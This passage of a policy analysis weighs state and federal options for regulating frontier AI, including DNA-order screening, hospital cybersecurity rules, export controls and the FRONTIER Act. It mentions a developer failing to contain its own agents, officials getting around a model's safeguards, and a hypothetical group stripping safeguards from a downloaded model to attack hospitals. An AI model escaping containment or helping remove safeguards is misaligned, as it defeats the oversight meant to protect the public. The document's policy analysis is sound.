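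A state can also put duties on likely victims, which works even if the attacker is anonymous and abroad. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require developers, inference providers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. The proposal, prompted by OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents, would spread responsibility well beyond the company, but its merits don't depend on who made it. New York has required hospitals to run cybersecurity programs since October 2025, and it also requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Such rules are expensive for small hospitals with old equipment, so a state may have to pay for part of the work.

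### Screening DNA orders

People who want to make a dangerous virus from written instructions usually need synthetic DNA. Sellers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Many large sellers do this voluntarily, but a buyer can look for a seller that doesn't.

A state could forbid laboratories within its borders to buy from sellers that don't screen. This would regulate buyers the state can inspect, which avoids most jurisdictional problems. Laboratories whose suppliers already screen would have to change little, though false alarms would delay some legitimate research.

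AI may help people get around the screening by designing proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. When Microsoft researchers and colleagues tested this in 2025, screening software missed many of the AI-designed variants. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Screening would also miss someone who owns a machine that makes DNA or who obtains a pathogen in another way, and it does not apply to most chemical weapons.

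### What the state buys

The dormant Commerce Clause mostly leaves a state free to choose its suppliers when it spends its own money. The Buy Clean California Act of 2017, for example, requires suppliers of steel, glass and insulation for state projects to meet emissions limits, wherever their factories are. A state could set similar conditions when it buys AI services, such as buying only from vendors whose models have passed an independent safety assessment. Such a requirement would reach small and foreign developers that want government business.

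California is setting up some of the necessary institutions. SB 813, which Newsom has signed, creates a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to act on selecting and regulating the verifiers, according to CalMatters, though Newsom has told agencies to work faster.

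A state purchasing standard that applies equally to vendors from every country is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a ban on Chinese products. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies bidding for state contracts if they did business in Burma, because Congress had already adopted its own sanctions. But a laboratory that gives its model weights away and sells nothing to governments has no state contracts to lose by ignoring the standard.

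### An attack with a downloaded model

Suppose a foreign laboratory with no American business publishes a model about as capable as GLM-5.3, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A criminal group in a country that doesn't extradite to the United States downloads it, removes its safeguards and runs it on a rented server abroad. When a software company publishes a security fix, the group uses the model to work out what flaw it fixes, breaks into a chain of Californian hospitals and demands a ransom. In a second case, a California resident downloads the same model and asks it for help with a biological weapon. The table assumes the state has adopted every measure.

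| Measure | Attack on the hospitals | Biological plot |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1's 10^25 threshold | No effect, since the model is below it | No effect |
| SB 27's limits on research | No effect | No effect |
| Designation of the model | Warns hosts and hospitals, if it comes in time | Warns hosts |
| Checks on large cloud customers | No effect on a group renting eight chips | No effect |
| Monitoring by inference providers | No effect, since the group runs its own copy | Only if the person uses such a service |
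| Removal from hosting sites | Slight delay | May stop someone with little skill |
| Duties on deployers | No effect | No effect |
| Criminal law | Applies, but an arrest is unlikely | Allows an arrest before any attack |
| Security rules for hospitals | May prevent the break-in | No effect |
| DNA screening | No effect | May block the order and alert the police |
| State purchasing rules | No effect | No effect |

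How quickly hospitals install updates matters most in the first case. If the group needs two days to turn the fix into a working attack, a hospital that installs updates within a day is safe from it, while one that takes 30 days is exposed for 28. A state with no power over the laboratory that trained a new model could still warn hospitals that the model can do this work in two days, which might persuade managers at the slower ones to hurry.

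The person in the second case is easier to stop, because a physical weapon requires materials, equipment and time. If the DNA seller flags the order, the police have a name and a delivery address in a state where they can make an arrest. If the person gets the material some other way, the police would have to rely on a tip or on the person making a mistake.

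## What federal law could reach, and whether it should replace state law

Unlike the states, the federal government can stop American firms from selling chips to a foreign AI company, cut the company off from dollar payments, spy on it and negotiate with its government. People who want Congress to take over AI regulation from the states often cite these powers. The federal government has used some of them on AI developers, but none works on a model that people have already downloaded.

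### Powers that states lack

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licenses to export the most powerful AI chips to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was getting advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. After Washington tightened them in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which does about 15% as many operations a second as an H100. A training run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 30,000 H100s about 96 days would take the same number of H20s:

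**96 days ÷ 0.15 = 640 days**

That is long enough to deter most developers. But a Chinese company can often rent better chips in another country, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of the much faster H200 to China case by case. Chip controls also do little to limit smaller training runs, and even less to limit use, since GLM-5.3 can run on a single server.

The department can also restrict exports to a single company. In January 2025 it put Z.ai on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a license to send the company goods or technology covered by export rules. The listing does not stop Z.ai from publishing models for Americans to download, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 nineteen months after it was listed.

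The federal government has tried to control exports of models as well as chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a license requirement for exporting the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before most companies had to comply.

A year later the same administration went further by restricting a single company's models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company withdrew both models to comply, according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News,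 2026).

Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), while Anthropic disputed the government's reasons. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The administration lifted them on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

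The federal government took two leading models off the market within days, which no state has done. But their developer, Anthropic, was an American company that the state laws already cover, and the order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. If it had published the weights on June 9, people abroad would have had three days to copy them.

Commerce can also ban technology services from companies that a foreign adversary controls. In June 2024 it banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, which then left the American market. It does not appear to have banned an AI model this way. Congress can impose a ban too, as it did with a 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it removed from American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, but President Trump postponed enforcement for a year while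 negotiating a deal. A federal ban on a Chinese chatbot might therefore survive in court and still depend on whether the president wanted to enforce it.

Sanctions are the harshest of the economic powers. The Treasury can freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, though it does not appear to have done this to any leading model developer. In December 2021 it took the milder step of barring Americans from investing in SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. SenseTime delayed its share sale in Hong Kong but completed it that month. Full sanctions would hurt a developer that sells subscriptions to Americans more than one that releases its model weights for free.

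Federal agencies can also gather intelligence on foreign laboratories, which may be the only way to learn of a secret training run in China. The federal government drew on some of what it knew when it publicly made accusations of distillation in September, but an accusation alone doesn't make a laboratory change its safety practices. Only it can sign a treaty, but no treaty yet limits what a developer may train or release.

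Congress could also make it easier to sue foreign developers. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), a case about terrorism victims, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows federal courts broader jurisdiction over foreign defendants than state courts. Congress could try to extend that jurisdiction to foreign developers whose models reach Americans. The dormant Commerce Clause wouldn't stand in the way, because it limits only the states. A federal court would still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

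### Weights that people have already downloaded

No federal order can delete a published model from thousands of private computers, many of them abroad. The law also gives officials little power over published models. Export rules generally don't apply to software that its owner has made freely available. Congress has barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials", such as films and publications. Two federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok, but no court has decided whether the limit protects model weights.

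The government lost a similar fight over encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for exporting a munition without a license, then dropped the case in 1996. By then people around the world had the program, and the government relaxed most of its controls on encryption software by 2000.

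Congress could make it a crime to download certain AI models. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have banned imports of AI technology from China, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. The ban would have deterred American companies and researchers who use Chinese models for ordinary work, including finding flaws in their own software, but it would not have stopped a criminal group in another country.

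Congress has more power than a state over the companies that distribute model weights. It could require American developers to give notice before publishing the weights of a dangerous model, or make hosting sites and cloud companies nationwide follow one set of rules. That would block the easiest way to avoid a state rule, which is to use a host in another state. None of the main federal proposals on frontier models does this.

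### What Washington has proposed

President Trump's December 2025 executive order targeted state AI laws rather than AI developers. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a court to block it. It doesn't appear to have challenged the three safety laws yet. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt state AI laws, CSIS reports.

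A second order, in June, set up a voluntary program for companies to give the government early access to their models. By then, CAISI, the federal testing center, had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

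The accord could bring outside auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires them. But it covers only six companies, all of them large and American, and any of them can leave because it is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception, though it would first have to find out that the company had broken it.

Congress has more ambitious proposals. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft has the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the state laws and many of the same duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists fines of up to $1 million a day, audits by federally licensed organizations, and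 protection from retaliation for contractors as well as employees.

The draft would bind fewer developers than the state laws do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft applies only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The state laws give even the smallest frontier developers some duties. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to produce a transparency report under California law today, but would have no duties under the draft.

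In July Obernolte introduced the parts on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). This version sets no minimum revenue for the basic duties. It counts a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up that spent $2 billion and had $100 million in revenue over those three years would be large under this bill but not under the state laws. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $250 million a year on AI would be large under the state laws but not under this bill. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and had no revenue would avoid the heavier duties under both.

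The FRONTIER Act would also fix some of the gaps in the state laws. A developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, even if no one had been hurt yet, and any loss of control over one. The loss-of-control rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods. The order would also apply to altered copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid a suspension by distilling the model.

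But such an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them to break it. It probably wouldn't bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government acted for the same reason as in June, it would have to give its basis in writing and let the company contest it. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders but might slow the response to a real emergency.

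The third proposal is a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover developers that state laws miss, but it would give the government only weak power to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could do so only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the government would also have to convince a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of officials or evaluators. Hashim does consider the draft's rules on company security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's.

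| Measure | Legal force | Whom it would add to state coverage | Effect on state safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Binds federal agencies | Nobody | Threatens lawsuits and loss of funds |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary | Nobody | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody | None |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Nobody, and it drops the smallest frontier developers | Blocks laws on model development for three years |
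| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | No new developers, but heavier duties for some rich start-ups | Blocks rules on disclosure, audits and incidents, with no end date |
| Anthropic's draft | Draft | Some developers between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Blocks frontier safety laws and state orders to suspend a model |

The two congressional proposals could make it easier to enforce the law against foreign developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, because the Justice Department could sue them in federal court. Neither proposal covers DeepSeek's V3, or a model like GLM-5.3 if it was trained with less computation than that. The claim that only Congress can close the gaps is therefore partly right about Congress's powers, but these proposals would leave most of the gaps open.

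### Whether one federal rule should replace the state laws

Supporters of preemption argue that a national baseline would reduce fragmentation and support innovation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Following one set of rules instead of many would save developers a modest amount today, because the three state laws are so similar. The saving would grow if California passed AB 1 and SB 27 while other states adopted different rules. The states' deadlines for reporting incidents already differ, and AB 1 would widen the difference.

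A federal law would also directly protect people in the other 47 states, who now depend on companies applying California's rules everywhere. To pass, it may have to preempt state laws. Axios reports that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, so a bill that added federal duties on top of the state ones would probably struggle to pass.

Opponents worry that Congress will remove the state duties before replacing them with equal ones. The FRONTIER Act's text would allow this. Its preemption clause has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California would lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework duty that day, and the federal duty would not begin before March 2028.

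The clause could also block state rules that the bill doesn't replace. It stops states from requiring developers to report safety incidents with any AI model, but the federal reporting duty covers only models above 10^26 FLOP. If a smaller model was good at hacking, a state couldn't require incident reports on it, and the federal duty wouldn't cover it. The clause's limits on state disclosure and audit rules are less clear, because they refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models.

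Preemption would leave many state powers intact. Both congressional proposals preserve laws that apply to everyone, so California could still sue OpenAI for unfair business practices. States could also keep their rules on hospital security, DNA orders and government purchases. Those rules do more than SB 53 to address the risk from someone using a downloaded model. SB 27's limits on research might also survive the FRONTIER Act, which would block state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports but doesn't mention limits on computation. But the Great American AI Act would block any state law that specifically regulates model development, including SB 27, for three years.

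ARI makes the best case against copying SB 53 unchanged into federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix a weak law fairly quickly, but Congress can take years to change one even when most people agree on the change. A law that works as a first step in a state could therefore become a ceiling for the whole country. ARI says SB 53 lacks verification, minimum standards and emergency powers. It wants a federal law to include these and to let officials update the rules. The federal proposals have some of these features.

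| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | Licensed auditors for large developers | Yearly audits for large developers, licensed assessors for the very largest | Evaluators who need no license |
| Minimum standards | Auditors judge whether precautions are adequate | Commerce sets minimum requirements for frameworks | None |
| Updating by officials | Mostly recommendations | Can raise the size thresholds but not lower them | None |
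| Emergency powers | None | Commerce can suspend a model | Commerce must ask a court |

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, which is the bill's worst flaw for anyone worried about smaller developers. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as estimated, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. Officials would then need to lower the threshold to keep covering models with that ability.

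Anthropic urged Congress in June not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Its own draft falls short of that standard on most of ARI's points. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to rewrite the preemption language after safety advocates objected. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

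Congress could get most of the benefits of a single rule with less risk by ending a state duty for a particular developer only when an equal federal duty begins to apply to that developer. Large developers would soon have one set of rules, and states could still regulate anyone the federal law left out. Those developers would have to deal with two systems for a year or so, which is a small burden for firms their size.

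None of this is likely to happen soon. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act is much narrower than that ban, but it has also drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

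### What an agreement between countries would add

China's government can inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou and stop it from publishing a model's weights, which no American law can do. An agreement that included China could therefore stop the release of a dangerous open-weight model before anyone downloads it.

The Great American AI Act would instead have the United States form coalitions with like-minded governments to promote technical standards, excluding China unless American trade officials certify that China follows world trade rules. This might help allies test models in the same way, but it would leave out the country that produces many of the strongest open-weight models.

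Britain's proposal could include China, which belongs to the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 can't force its members to keep their promises, so each government would still have to pass and enforce its own rules. China could do this more easily than most, because it already requires a security assessment before many AI services launch.

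Newsweek reports that Microsoft has called for international cooperation and coordinated procedures for serious incidents. Faster warnings would help even without limits on models. If a Chinese laboratory found that its new model could turn security fixes into attacks within hours, and told other governments a month before releasing it, hospitals in California would have time to prepare.

A limit on publishing weights would be easier to check than a limit on training, because a laboratory can hide a training run, but other governments would notice a public release the same day. Getting China to agree would be harder, since free models help its companies win users abroad. American developers that publish weights, such as Amazon, would have to accept the same limit. Models released before the agreement would stay in circulation, so at best the limit would keep publicly available models from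 becoming more capable.
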